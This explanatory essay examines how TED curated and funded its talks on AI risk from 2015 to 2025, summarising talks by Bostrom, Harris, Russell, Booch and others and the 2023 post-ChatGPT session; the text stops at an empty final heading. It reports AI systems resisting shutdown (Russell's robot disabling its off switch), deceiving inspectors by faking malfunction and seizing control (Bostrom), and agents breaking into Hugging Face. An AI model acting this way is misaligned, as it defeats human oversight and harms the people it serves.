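# How TED chose its speakers on AI risk, 2015 to 2025

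## How TED picks speakers and who pays for its stages

TED (technology, entertainment and design) is a non-profit based in New York that runs conferences of short talks and posts many of the talks online for free. Richard Saul Wurman, an architect, and Harry Marks, a broadcast designer, organised the first conference in Monterey, California, in 1984, according to the journalist Oscar Schwartz's history of TED in The Drift. Chris Anderson, a British media entrepreneur, bought TED through a charitable foundation in 2001 and led it for about 25 years. In October, TED announced that Sal Khan, founder of the online teaching charity Khan Academy, would join its board as "Vision Steward", with Logan McClure Davda as chief executive (TED, 2025).

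Since 2015, TED has also been one of the places where a general audience hears that advanced AI might be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that case at the 2015 conference, and Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, gave an interview there in 2025. Some critics think TED amplifies fears of doom, while others think it gives the leaders of AI companies an easy platform. Both criticisms are partly about who chooses the speakers and who funds the events.

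A few terms recur in the talks. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future.

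### From nomination to video

When Anderson took over, the annual conference drew about 500 people. TED began putting talks online in 2006. Anderson admits in eNCA's *Exiting TED leader clings to tech optimism* that this could have stopped people paying to come. Demand for seats rose instead. By April 2017 the talks had 6.1 billion online views, according to *TED Goes Corporate* (Entis, 2017) in Fortune. An invitation therefore gives a speaker far more than 15 minutes in front of a rich audience, and the people who choose the speakers influence which ideas spread.

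Those people are TED's curators, in effect its programme editors. In answers to would-be speakers from 2024 or earlier, TED says it searches all year and also takes nominations from anyone, including people nominating themselves, their employer or a client. Extra nominations for the same person make no difference.

TED decides which nominees to invite mostly by judgement. "Curation is basically editing a human magazine," Cyndi Stivers, TED's director of curation, told the media trade body FIPP in *TED’s Cyndi Stivers*. She puts a scientist next to a comedian next to a poet, and doesn't trust audience data to predict which talk will work six months later. She thinks a lot of curation is still instinct, which makes it hard for an outsider to reconstruct why one AI researcher got a slot and another didn't.

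TED's team then works with the speaker well before the conference, shaping and rehearsing the talk. Talks are limited to 18 minutes, and TED says it enforces the limit for everyone. It pays speakers no fee, but it covers their travel and hotel and gives them a pass to the whole event. TED has no keynotes and very rarely holds panels, although it says it has held debates. This format has a drawback for disputed subjects, because nobody interrupts a solo talk and any answer has to come from another speaker in a separate slot. Interviews are an exception, and Anderson used them with several heads of AI companies.

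TED makes its last selection after the talk, when it decides whether to post the recording. It warns speakers that it does not automatically post everything from its stage, though it hopes to post most of it. The best-known dispute over this concerned Nick Hanauer, a venture capitalist and early Amazon investor who argued at a TED event in March 2012 that the middle class, not the wealthy, creates jobs. According to Salon (2012), which drew on the National Journal's reporting, a TED official wrote to Hanauer in late April, eager to release the talk. In May TED changed course and told him that the remarks were too political, according to the account reproduced at downes.ca. Anderson publicly defended the decision by saying that TED posts only talks that are "truly special", and in a statement of 17 May, quoted by Snopes, he called the story misleading. The reasons given to Hanauer and to the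 public may both have been true, but the difference between them is grounds for caution about relying on any single explanation of what TED does or doesn't publish.

### What the rules say about sponsors and balance

TED says that sponsoring the conference does not come with "a guaranteed speaking slot", but its curators can still invite an executive whose company is a sponsor.

TED is stricter with TEDx, the local events that volunteers organise under its licence. It bars sponsors from speaking at all and bars organisers from giving them any influence over the programme. Under its guidelines for organisers, speakers may never use "the TED or TEDx stage" to pitch products, plug books or ask for funding. Business leaders may speak if an idea drives the talk. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to the head of an AI company, whose product and big idea are nearly the same thing. TED gives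 organisers only the rule of thumb that if something feels like an advertisement, it probably is one.

TED's rules on balance are looser. TED calls itself nonpartisan and "not a place for partisan slams and one-sided arguments". In the "curation approach" statement that accompanies its *Speakers* page for the 2027 conference, TED promises a neutral space for debate, adds that "Skeptics are welcome", and says that people can learn from speakers they disagree with. Neither statement requires a contested talk to have an opponent or two sides to get equal time. TED says that it bases its decisions on a separate set of curation guidelines, so these public statements are not its whole policy.

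TED's closest rule to a balance requirement applies only within individual TEDx talks. In its fact-checking guide, TED asks TEDx organisers to check whether a speaker has left out counter-arguments or limitations, because a talk without any may not present the idea honestly.

TED also has a preference about tone. Stivers says that TED's viewers are "looking for hope and good information" and that TED won't give them rants or angry diatribes. An alarming talk can meet that standard, but a talk that is only angry, or that leaves the audience with nothing to do, is probably less likely to be chosen.

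### Who chooses and who pays at each kind of event

TED runs or licenses several kinds of event, and who controls the programme varies a good deal between them. The table draws on TED's *Conferences* page, its TEDx rules and Entis's reporting.

| Event | Who chooses the speakers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Main stage, the flagship annual conference | TED's curators | Attendees, corporate sponsors and donors |
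| TEDSummit (Banff 2016, Edinburgh 2019) | TED's curators | Attendees pay fees; TED gives no breakdown of other funding |
| TED Institute, such as TED@IBM | TED has the final word; the client may suggest people | The client |
| TEDx | Local volunteer organisers | Local sponsors and ticket buyers |
| TED AI, conferences on AI since October 2023 | Not stated in TED's overview | Not stated in TED's overview |

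TED held its main conference in Vancouver for most of 2015 to 2025, but moved it to Monterey in 2021. TED (2026) has announced a move to San Diego for March 2027, under the theme "Our terrifying, exhilarating future". TEDSummit was a smaller gathering for TED's most committed followers, including past speakers and TEDx organisers.

TED founded the TED Institute in 2013. Companies paid $1.5 million or more for TED to prepare a one-day conference, Entis reported in 2017. TED's staff looked within the company for ideas worthy of a talk, chose the venue, coached the speakers, then hosted and filmed the event. The company's executives could propose topics and speakers, but TED made the final decisions. TED posted the videos on a branded part of its website and put the best ones on its main page. Clients included IBM, Intel, Unilever and UPS.

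Anderson told Entis that the Institute used the same curatorial process as any other TED event. That is only partly reassuring. The curators may apply the same standards, but they apply them to a pool of people that the client employs or proposes. On its page for prospective partners in February 2020, TED also said that ideal members would be "keen to invest" in the wider TED world, so the programme doubled as a way of recruiting long-term supporters. None of this means that a talk from such an event is wrong or insincere. It does matter for Grady Booch, the IBM scientist whose rebuttal of the superintelligence warnings came from TED@IBM. (The Khan TED Institute, which Khan Academy's *Introducing the Khan TED Institute, a New Approach to Higher Education* (2026) describes, is a separate plan for higher education.)

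At TEDx events, by contrast, TED has little say over talks beforehand and some say afterwards. More than 4,000 TEDx events take place each year, according to TED figures reported in *TEDNext conference in Atlanta canceled* (Wenk, 2026). TED admits that it can't watch every talk before publication, but it reserves the right to reject, remove or annotate any talk. It also features some on its website. Schwartz stood in for a friend at a TEDx event in Sydney in 2015, spoke about computer-generated poetry, and later found the talk on TED's website. A Swiss university then offered Schwartz an expenses-paid trip as an expert on "creative A.I.", though Schwartz denied being one.

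A viewer can therefore find main-stage talks, talks from companies' paid events and talks that volunteers commissioned on the same website. Anyone who counts "TED talks on AI" without separating these three kinds would credit TED's curators with choices that other people made or paid for.

### TED's income, 2015 to 2025

TED took in $66.2 million in 2015. According to Anderson, about 40% of that came from corporate sponsorship, the largest source. Donations made up 35%, and some of the rest came from tickets, which sold for $8,500 to $17,000 each. The TED Institute brought in about $5 million, under 8% of the total, and Entis reported that TED expected $7 million from it in 2017.

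Revenue has grown since 2015. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Ted Foundation Inc* show revenue of $71.9 million in 2020, $86.5 million in 2021, $82.8 million in 2022 (with a loss of $15 million) and $101.2 million in 2023. LucidoData's *TED FOUNDATION INC* puts 2024 at $113.2 million, and Grantable's *Ted Foundation Inc* puts 2025 at $91.2 million, a fall of about a fifth. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2015 figure, because the foundation that now files the returns reported only $2,500 of revenue as late as 2018.

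The newer figures can't update the 40% because they have no separate line for sponsorship. In 2023 contributions made up 46% of revenue and "other income" 49%. Grantable counts $116.2 million in grants to the foundation from 2019 to 2024, led by the National Philanthropic Trust ($35.3 million), the Benificus Foundation ($30.2 million) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($12.5 million). The National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation manage giving accounts for other people, so their names are little guide to where the money started. Corporate money clearly mattered a great deal to TED in 2015, but these totals don't show how much of it has come from AI companies since then.

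TED acknowledges the tension. "We talk about that a lot," Anderson told Entis, adding that if TED had to choose between money and its commitment to ideas, "we wouldn't take the money". ProPublica lists no salary for Anderson as the foundation's president in any year from 2020 to 2023.

### Anderson's own view of AI

Anderson was the head of TED and its most visible curator, so his opinions on AI are worth knowing. *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* (Anderson, 2015) is his answer to that year's question from the online magazine Edge, "What do you think about machines that think?"

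Anderson argues in the essay that thinking is humanity's "super-power", and that people took over the planet by modeling the future and then acting to bring it about. Something with much more of that power would therefore be "a very big deal". He thinks it "incredibly unlikely" that Homo sapiens will still be the dominant intelligence on Earth in a thousand years, rather than a historical footnote. Whether becoming a footnote would be bad depends on the transition, he says, and he accepts that in many scenarios a superintelligence "takes us out" as unpleasantly as humans presumably dealt with the Neanderthals.

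He then argues that future machines would draw on what people contribute instead of destroying them, and that the two would gradually merge into one connected brain. The essay closes with this idea: "Once we had neurons. Now we are becoming the neurons." He reasons that intelligence gains from connection, since a society is smarter than a person and a search engine that links a million websites is worth more than any one of them.

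Anderson's step from connection to safety is weak. A larger network may always beat a smaller one, but that doesn't mean the network has to include people. Anderson himself expects humanity's distinctive contribution to "gradually fade", which would also weaken his reason for keeping humans involved.

Still, the essay gives a fairly good idea of Anderson's outlook. In the year of Bostrom's talk, he took the possibility of catastrophe seriously but was hopeful overall. He was still hopeful when he handed TED over, telling the news agency AFP that AI "used right" could help people become their best selves. His harshest criticism was of social media. This outlook may partly explain TED's later line-ups, but that is an inference, since Anderson wrote nothing in the essay about whom TED should invite.

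### The criticism that TED sells uplift

The broadest complaint about TED applies to its talks in general, not just those on AI. Writing in The Drift in 2022, Schwartz argues that TED talks keep telling the same story, in which the future looks frightening, very smart people close to the technology industry have found the solution, and the solution mainly needs spreading. Schwartz calls this style "inspiresting", a blend of inspiring and interesting, and says it makes telling a story about an idea feel like carrying it out. The main example is Elizabeth Holmes, who promoted Theranos's blood tests at a medical TED conference in 2014, when many insiders already knew that the technology didn't work.

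The evidence is a list of failed predictions, with no count of those that came true. The list includes driverless cars, which have since become a working taxi service in several American cities. The argument is more persuasive as a description of TED's format, though, and it doesn't imply that TED avoids frightening subjects. Schwartz's opening example is Bill Gates's 2015 talk on pandemics, in which Gates scared the audience and then offered a plan. A warning about superintelligence can follow the same format as long as the speaker offers some kind of remedy.

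Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of media and design, made an earlier version of the case at a TEDx event in 2013. He described an astrophysicist who lost a donor's support for not being inspiring enough and was told to be more like the popular writer Malcolm Gladwell. The Georgia Straight's *Professor Benjamin Bratton skewers TED as harmful infotainment (video)* quotes his description of the usual TED talk as a mixture of epiphany and personal testimony that gives the audience a brief sense of wonder. In an excerpt in Progressive Geographies' *Benjamin Bratton on the problem with TED talks* (2014), he asks why so little of the promised future ever happens. A commentary in Common Dreams (2012), prompted by the Hanauer affair, accuses TED of a "denial of politics" because it presents progress as a matter of big ideas and leaves out the fights over them.

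Anderson replied in *TED isn't a recipe for 'civilisational disaster'* (The Guardian, January 2014). He recalled that bloggers had greeted the free talks warmly at first, and contrasted this with the reception the talks got once people were watching more than two million a day. Open Culture (2014), writing from outside TED, answered Bratton more directly. It pointed out that his story about the donor wasn't about TED, and asked for evidence that any scholar or funding body had changed course because of TED. Bratton had offered none, and the objection seems right on that narrower question of influence. Bratton's talk did very well online as a TEDx video.

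## Superintelligence warnings, a rebuttal and the AI ethics talks, 2015 to 2022

Between 2015 and 2018, four speakers warned TED audiences about superintelligence. The earlier speakers mostly explained the danger, and the later ones spent more time on remedies. In the same years, TED also posted a rebuttal by an IBM scientist and talks by people more worried about the algorithms already in use.

### Bostrom and Harris on the danger

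The earliest warning came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who led Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) told the March conference that he and his colleagues had asked leading AI experts when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could do almost any job at least as well as an adult. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. He saw no reason for progress to stop there, since neurons fire about 200 times a second and transistors switch billions of times.

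Bostrom's main argument is that intelligence, which he treats as skill at steering the future towards a chosen outcome, does not guarantee that the outcome is one people would want. An AI given the goal of making humans smile would do amusing things while it was weak, but once superintelligent it would find it more effective to take control of the world and stick electrodes into people's faces. An AI with a hard mathematical problem to solve might turn the planet into a giant computer, and it would have a reason to treat people as threats because they could stop it. Bostrom calls these "cartoon examples". Like the story of King Midas, whose food turned to gold, they show that a powerful system with a badly specified goal can do exactly what someone asked and still ruin them.

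Bostrom then takes up the obvious reply, that people would just shut the machine off. He says they might depend on it too much, and asks where the internet's off switch is. He adds that a clever opponent plans ahead, and that the Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off but never managed it. Locking the AI inside a secure computer doesn't reassure him either, because human hackers already find bugs and talk employees into giving up their login details. An AI could even fake a malfunction to manipulate the programmers who came to inspect it. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, in *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that even a perfectly secure computer wouldn't help if somebody else built a dangerous AI and released it on purpose.

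Bostrom ends the talk by outlining a remedy. He wants an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what people value and is motivated to act on it. He also wants researchers to solve as much of this problem as they can before anyone builds a superintelligence, and he is "fairly optimistic" that they can. Haas (2015), in a post also called *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, found the prescription optimistic but doubted that it would calm anyone who had watched people turn code into weapons. Another LessWrong commenter found no indication of how to solve the problem. That criticism seems fair, since Bostrom describes what a solution would do but says little about how to build one.

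Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author known for his books on religion, spoke at TEDSummit in June 2016. In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming must reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. His argument doesn't depend on the speed of progress, because any steady progress would eventually lead to superintelligence. He thinks only a catastrophe big enough to destroy civilisation would stop that progress.

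Harris argues that machines far more competent than people could treat people with the disregard that people show ants. People don't hate ants and sometimes step over them, he says, but they destroy them "without a qualm" when an anthill is in the way of a building. He adds that circuits run about a million times faster than brain chemistry, so a machine no smarter than a team of Stanford researchers would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week.

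Harris makes a better case that superintelligence will arrive than that it will be a disaster. His three assumptions don't concern the machine's goals. For those he relies on the ant analogy, which shows that an indifferent superior is dangerous but not that a machine trained by people would be indifferent. His figure of 20,000 years is also doubtful, because faster circuits don't produce faster thought if each thought takes many more steps, and laboratory experiments would still take as long as they do now. Harris admits he has no solution, but he recommends that more people think about the problem and suggests something like a Manhattan Project to avoid an arms race and keep AI in line with human interests.

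### Russell and Tegmark on what to do

Ten months later TED gave the subject to someone with a research programme. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) reminded the April conference that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had raised the worry in 1951. His example shows how a robot with a fixed goal could resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. Told to fetch coffee, the robot works out that someone might switch it off, that it "can't fetch the coffee" if it's dead, and that it should therefore disable its off switch.

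Russell proposes to build machines on three principles:

- The machine's only objective is to realise what humans want.
- It does not know for certain what that is.
- It learns about it mainly by watching the choices people make.

The second principle gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants will infer that the owner would switch it off only for doing something wrong, which it aims to avoid. Russell says the strength of this incentive depends directly on how uncertain the robot is, and that a theorem shows people are better off with such a machine than without it.

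Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Going ahead regardless is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one, leaving the switch alone is worth 6, because the owner will stop a bad plan before it loses any points. But once the robot is certain that the plan is good, it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, and it should expect to do worse if the owner sometimes makes mistakes.

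Chris Anderson came close to raising this weakness after the talk. He asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting itself. Russell answered that the machine would become more certain only as it became more correct. That assumes it learns correctly, and a machine that grew confident in a wrong answer would have the same reason as the coffee robot to resist being switched off. Anderson also asked about hardwiring the machine to obey anyone who reaches for the switch. Russell called that a terrible idea, because nobody wants a five-year-old to be able to switch off a self-driving car on the way to preschool. His machine would defer more to rational people than to random or malicious ones, so it would have to judge who is rational enough to stop it. These were good questions, but no one asked the other three speakers any in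 the talks that TED posted.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for the safe use of powerful technology and that had published Haas's post. In his April 2018 talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he compared AI to a rocket, which needs power, steering and a destination. He said people learned to handle fire and cars by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher and the seat belt, but argued that with AGI the first mistake might be the last. He rejected the charge of scaremongering, calling his approach "safety engineering" and pointing out that NASA thought through everything that could go wrong before it launched Apollo 11.

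Tegmark's proposals for steering come from a list of 23 principles drawn up at a conference his institute held in Asilomar, California, in 2017. More than 1,000 AI researchers and industry leaders had signed the list. He picks three of the principles, which are to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, share the wealth that AI creates, and spend much more on safety research. He doesn't explain who would enforce these aims. He is franker than the others about disagreement over the destination. Some of his colleagues want to keep a superintelligence under control like "an enslaved god", and some would accept human extinction if the machines were worthy descendants. He prefers an AI that is free but shares human values, and he describes a future without disease or poverty in which people choose the kind of society they live in.

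The talks moved from alarm towards proposals, though not steadily, since Bostrom had sketched a remedy before Harris said he had none. TED's liking for hopeful talks may have contributed to the shift. It's also possible that there was more research to describe by 2017.

### Booch's rebuttal

Grady Booch, a chief scientist at IBM Research, gave TED's best-known reply to the warnings, between Harris's talk and Russell's. He spoke in San Francisco on 15 November 2016 at TED@IBM, an event that IBM had paid TED to produce. *Ingenuity starts with a spark* (2016), TED's own account of the day, lists outsiders such as the organisational psychologist Adam Grant as well as IBM staff, but nobody who argued the other side on superintelligence.

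In *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, Booch starts with a mission to Mars. A signal from Earth takes 13 minutes on average to arrive, so engineers want an AI on board the spacecraft to act as mission control. He compares it to HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "without the homicidal tendencies". He isn't afraid of such a machine, because engineers teach it instead of programming it. To build a legal assistant, he would teach it the law, along with the sense of mercy and justice that is part of the law.

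Like Booch, Bostrom wanted machines to learn human values, but the two disagreed about whether this would happen more or less by itself. Booch claimed only that the AI would "eventually embody some of our values", whereas Bostrom thought its values had to match human ones even in situations that nobody had tested.

Booch names Bostrom, with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as supporters, but never mentions Harris. Harris's talk had come out by early October, when Davey (2016) wrote about it in *Sam Harris TED Talk*. Booch summarizes Bostrom's argument poorly. He says the machines develop an "insatiable thirst for information", learn how to learn, and eventually discover that they have goals contrary to human needs. In Bostrom's TED2015 talk, the machines pursue the goals people gave them rather than discovering new ones, and the trouble comes from "misconceived or poorly specified goals". Booch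 is describing the book *Superintelligence* and says he doesn't have time to unpack all of it, but he leaves out the part of the argument he most needed to answer when making his own point about teaching.

Booch's next argument is that "super knowing is very different than super doing". He says HAL was dangerous only because it controlled the whole ship, and that a superintelligence would likewise need control of the whole world, which nobody is going to give it. This argument looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026) describes the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which presents findings by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Breaking into one company is far from controlling the world, but software can evidently get into a system without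 anyone giving it control.

"We can always unplug them," Booch adds, jokingly asking the audience not to tell Siri. Bostrom had answered this argument on TED's main stage 20 months earlier, and Booch doesn't respond to either of his points. The Mars mission further weakens Booch's argument. An AI is put in charge of that spacecraft because people on Earth are too far away to step in, and a crew that depends on it for mission control can't casually unplug it.

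Finally, Booch calls worry about superintelligence "a dangerous distraction" from problems that computing already causes, such as what to do when society needs less human labour. He could have held this view without IBM's money, since it was common in the field. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers already thought Bostrom's ideas implausible or a distraction. Still, IBM was selling AI as "cognitive computing", and Booch's list of better things to think about includes "cognitive healthcare".

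TED promoted both sides with equal energy. It introduced Harris's talk with "Scared of superintelligent AI? You should be" and promised that Booch's would calm viewers' "worst (sci-fi induced) fears".

### Three talks about harm already happening

People who had no interest in superintelligence also gave reasons to doubt Booch's optimism about teaching machines. They agreed that machines pick up human values from their training, but the values they had found were often bad.

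Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist of technology at the University of North Carolina, spoke at the same TEDSummit as Harris, as TED's blog post *The deciders* (2016) shows. In *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*, she describes asking a senior manager whether software that learns whom to hire from data on a company's past employees might be quietly rejecting people who were likely to become depressed. A friend of hers had built a system that could predict depression from social media months before any symptoms. The hiring software would contain no variable labelled "depression", so nobody would know where to look. The manager said she didn't want to hear another word about it. Tufekci's point is that a company couldn't tell if its own software was doing this, and she doesn't claim to have caught one. She also mentions Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, which answered "Toronto"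 to a question about US cities.

In *The era of blind faith in big data must end*, Cathy O'Neil (2017), a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, describes a documented case in which a secret formula scored New York's teachers. A head teacher who asked to see the formula was told that it was maths and she wouldn't understand it. After the New York Post published the scores, Gary Rubenstein found 665 teachers who had two, for instance because they taught maths to two year groups. He plotted one score against the other and got a cloud of dots. O'Neil calls the formula "almost a random number generator". She also says that the school district in Washington, DC, fired 206 teachers, including one whose principal and pupils' parents had recommended her highly.

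Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab when she found that face-detection software couldn't detect her face. In her talk *How I'm fighting bias in algorithms*, Buolamwini, who is Black, sits in front of a webcam that detects a lighter-skinned colleague at once but detects her only when she puts on a white mask. A robot at a Hong Kong start-up had also failed to detect her, because its developers had downloaded the same software. She blames training sets with too narrow a range of faces, and warns that American police are starting to use face recognition that nobody has audited for accuracy.

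These talks have more in common with Bostrom's than the usual opposition between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" suggests. O'Neil imagines Fox News, whose founder had lost his job after more than 20 women complained of sexual harassment, handing its hiring to an algorithm. If the algorithm defines success as staying four years and being promoted, it will learn to filter out women. This is the Midas mistake of specifying the wrong goal, on the scale of one company. The remedies are more practical than any in the superintelligence talks. All three speakers want audits, and O'Neil says these should check the data, the definition of success, the errors and whom they hurt, and the long-term effects.

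### Which talks reached the main stage

The table lists each talk's event and its view count from an archive of TED talks last updated on 12 January 2020. The archived count for Tufekci's talk is missing.

| Speaker | Event | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | TED2015, main stage | 4,632,705 |
| Harris | TEDSummit 2016 | 5,024,015 |
| Russell | TED2017, main stage | 1,465,832 |
| Tegmark | TED2018, main stage | 1,409,007 |
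| Booch | TED@IBM 2016, paid event | 2,866,438 |
| Tufekci | TEDSummit 2016 | – |
| O'Neil | TED2017, main stage | 1,391,460 |
| Buolamwini | TEDxBeaconStreet, local event | 1,223,943 |

Three of the four superintelligence warnings were given on the main stage, compared with one of the three ethics talks. TED's curators also chose Tufekci for TEDSummit, but volunteers found Buolamwini. TED then put her talk on its own site and changed the title from *Code4Rights, Code4All*. The main-stage difference suggests that TED preferred talks on superintelligence, but seven talks are far too few to establish this, and these are only the best-known. Tegmark had the opposite impression, and told the 2018 audience that almost nobody discussed where AI should lead, "not even here at TED", because everyone was fixated on short-term problems.

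Viewers had a clearer preference for talks that dwelt on the danger. Harris and Bostrom each drew more than three times the audience of Russell or Tegmark, whose talks offered proposals. The talks' ages explain little of this gap, since Tegmark's had reached only 1,663,696 plays by June 2026. Fame may explain more, as Harris already had a popular podcast. Booch's rebuttal, given at a company's paid event, reached nearly twice as many people as Russell's talk, which counts against the view that TED spread only fear.

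### The colder welcome of 2019

Bostrom, Harris, Russell and Tegmark did not blame any company by name. Tufekci and O'Neil both criticised Facebook, but Axios' *Big Tech loses its luster at TED* (2019) reports that the big technology firms still got a warm reception at TED until 2019. Google, Facebook and Microsoft had used earlier conferences to show off their new work.

The change came on 15 April 2019, when the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr spoke in a session on truth. She had helped expose how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In her talk, *Facebook's role in Brexit* (Cadwalladr, 2019), she accused Facebook of helping to subvert democracy. Fox News reported that she addressed Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, Twitter's Jack Dorsey and Google's founders as the "gods of Silicon Valley". She asked whether they wanted history to remember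 them as "the handmaidens to authoritarianism" (The Georgia Straight, *British investigative journalist Carole Cadwalladr sticks it to the gods*). Roger McNamee, another prominent critic of Facebook, spoke at the same conference.

Anderson promised to "hold a space" for Facebook's executives to reply, according to BBC's *Facebook challenged to give TED talk on political ads*. In 2014 the US National Security Agency had sent someone to answer Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked its secrets, but nobody came from Facebook. Dorsey appeared but mostly repeated old pledges, and he left by helicopter without staying for the usual meeting with attendees, according to MediaPost's *The Web's Dark Chapter Unveiled At TED 2019* (2019).

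Axios noted that Facebook sponsored that conference. The conference still featured two speakers hostile to the company, which is better evidence of the curators' independence than any of TED's written rules. However, this evidence concerns social media, and by 2019 it no longer took courage for a conference to criticise Facebook.

Cadwalladr took a larger risk. Arron Banks, a major funder of the Brexit campaign, sued her for libel that July, according to the encyclopedia entry *Carole Cadwalladr*. He objected to her saying, at TED and elsewhere, that he had been untruthful about his dealings with Russia's government. The talk had 3,749,529 views by January 2020. In *Speaking truth to tech gods*, she writes that it had about five million by the time she returned to TED in 2025.

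## The 2023 session after ChatGPT and the charge of amplifying doom

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When TED met in Vancouver the following April, it gave AI a session of its own. Anderson called AI "the most important conversation we will be having", according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*. In a show of hands, most of the audience said that AI excited them, and most also said that it scared them, as Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reports. Enthusiasm was stronger at a private dinner that week, where half of the 150 or so guests said they were "only excited" about AI and one said he was "only concerned", according to Tim Leberecht's *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI* (2023).

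Six people spoke in the session. Three of them, Greg Brockman, Alexandr Wang and Sal Khan, had a product or service to promote.

### Brockman's demonstration and Anderson's questions

Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, went first and showed features the company had not yet released. ChatGPT suggested a meal, drew a picture of it, sent the ingredients to a grocery delivery service and drafted a tweet about it. It then drew charts from a spreadsheet of about 167,000 AI papers. Brockman claimed that people can manage AI for good if they use it early and keep correcting it. He also said the tools would reach all ChatGPT users over the coming months. It's hard to see how the talk differed from the product pitches that TED's rules forbid. Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) called Brockman's view of AI "exceedingly promotional and sunny" and reported that a handful of people gave him a standing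 ovation.

After Brockman explained that larger models pick up abilities nobody taught them, Anderson asked him why there wasn't "a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging". Brockman replied that this was a matter of degree and timing, and that OpenAI would release its systems step by step, starting with tasks that people can easily check. A Chinese blog for people learning English, *跟TED演讲学英文*, reproduces the whole exchange.

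Anderson then asked how OpenAI's approach was responsible and not reckless. He had heard that it began as a non-profit that would hold the big companies to account and slow the field down if necessary, but ChatGPT had sent Google and Meta scrambling to catch up. Brockman said the alternative was to build something very powerful in secret, work out its safety at the end and hope, which had always terrified him. He said OpenAI had expected people to use an earlier model, GPT-3, for election misinformation, but the main abuse was Viagra spam. Brockman didn't say whether OpenAI had started a race, and Anderson moved on.

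Finally, Anderson asked whether Brockman would open a box that very probably holds wonderful gifts but has a 1% chance of releasing unimaginable evils. "Absolutely not," Brockman said, adding that he would rather have such a box 500 years away than five. But he thought the choice was unrealistic. Chips and algorithms improve anyway, so if nobody combines them for a while, whoever finally does will get a sudden leap in power that society has had no time to prepare for. Brockman called this an "overhang".

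The argument works only if chips and algorithms would improve at about the same speed whatever OpenAI did. Anderson had suggested otherwise in his previous question. If ChatGPT made rivals invest more, releasing it gave people time to adjust to one model but also made the next ones arrive sooner.

### Choi, Marcus, Wang and Khan

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, spoke second. In *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, she described asking GPT-4 how long 30 pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours. It wrongly answered 30 hours. Choi doubted that bigger models alone would fix such errors, and compared the attempt to trying to reach the Moon by adding an inch at a time to the world's tallest building. She wanted smaller, open models that researchers could inspect and teach common sense. When Anderson objected that recent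 progress had looked more breathtaking than an inch at a time, she agreed that nobody yet knew how far AI could improve through scale.

Choi also used Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns people into raw material. She blamed the outcome on the machine's lack of "basic human understanding about human values". But Bostrom, as in his 2015 talk, was worried about a machine's goals rather than its understanding, so common sense alone wouldn't make it safe.

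Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author, was most concerned about misinformation. According to TED's summary, his talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), called for a global non-profit organisation to regulate AI. He and Reuel made the same proposal in an Economist article, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. Marcus had no product on show, but he told Fox News, in *AI expert taps UN officials*, that the project would probably need philanthropists' money to get started.

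Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued in *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race* that the United States had fallen behind China in military AI. He said that China spends ten times as much on it as a share of its military budget, and that American technology companies have shied away from government contracts. Scale, by contrast, has worked with the Department of Defense, according to CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, and Wang described how its software had assessed war damage to more than 370,000 buildings in Ukraine. He may have been right about China, but he was proposing that the government buy more of what his company sells.

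Khan closed the session, two years before TED named him its "Vision Steward". He said AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen", according to Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk*. He demonstrated Khanmigo, a tutor that asks pupils questions instead of giving them answers. His charity offered it by subscription, and it ran on OpenAI's technology. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI had shown Khan the model that became GPT-4, according to Computer History Museum's *Sal Khan on AI + Education* (2025). Brockman, his partner in the product, had opened the session and thanked Khan on stage for spending 20 hours helping to train the model.

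Axios noted that speakers said less about jobs, AI further advantaging the rich and powerful, and harm to already marginalised people. That seems fair, though Choi did warn that only a few companies could afford to build the largest models, and that the web pages used to train them were full of racism and sexism. But these were brief remarks in a talk about common sense, whereas in 2017 TED had given O'Neil a whole main-stage talk on such harms.

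### Yudkowsky's six minutes

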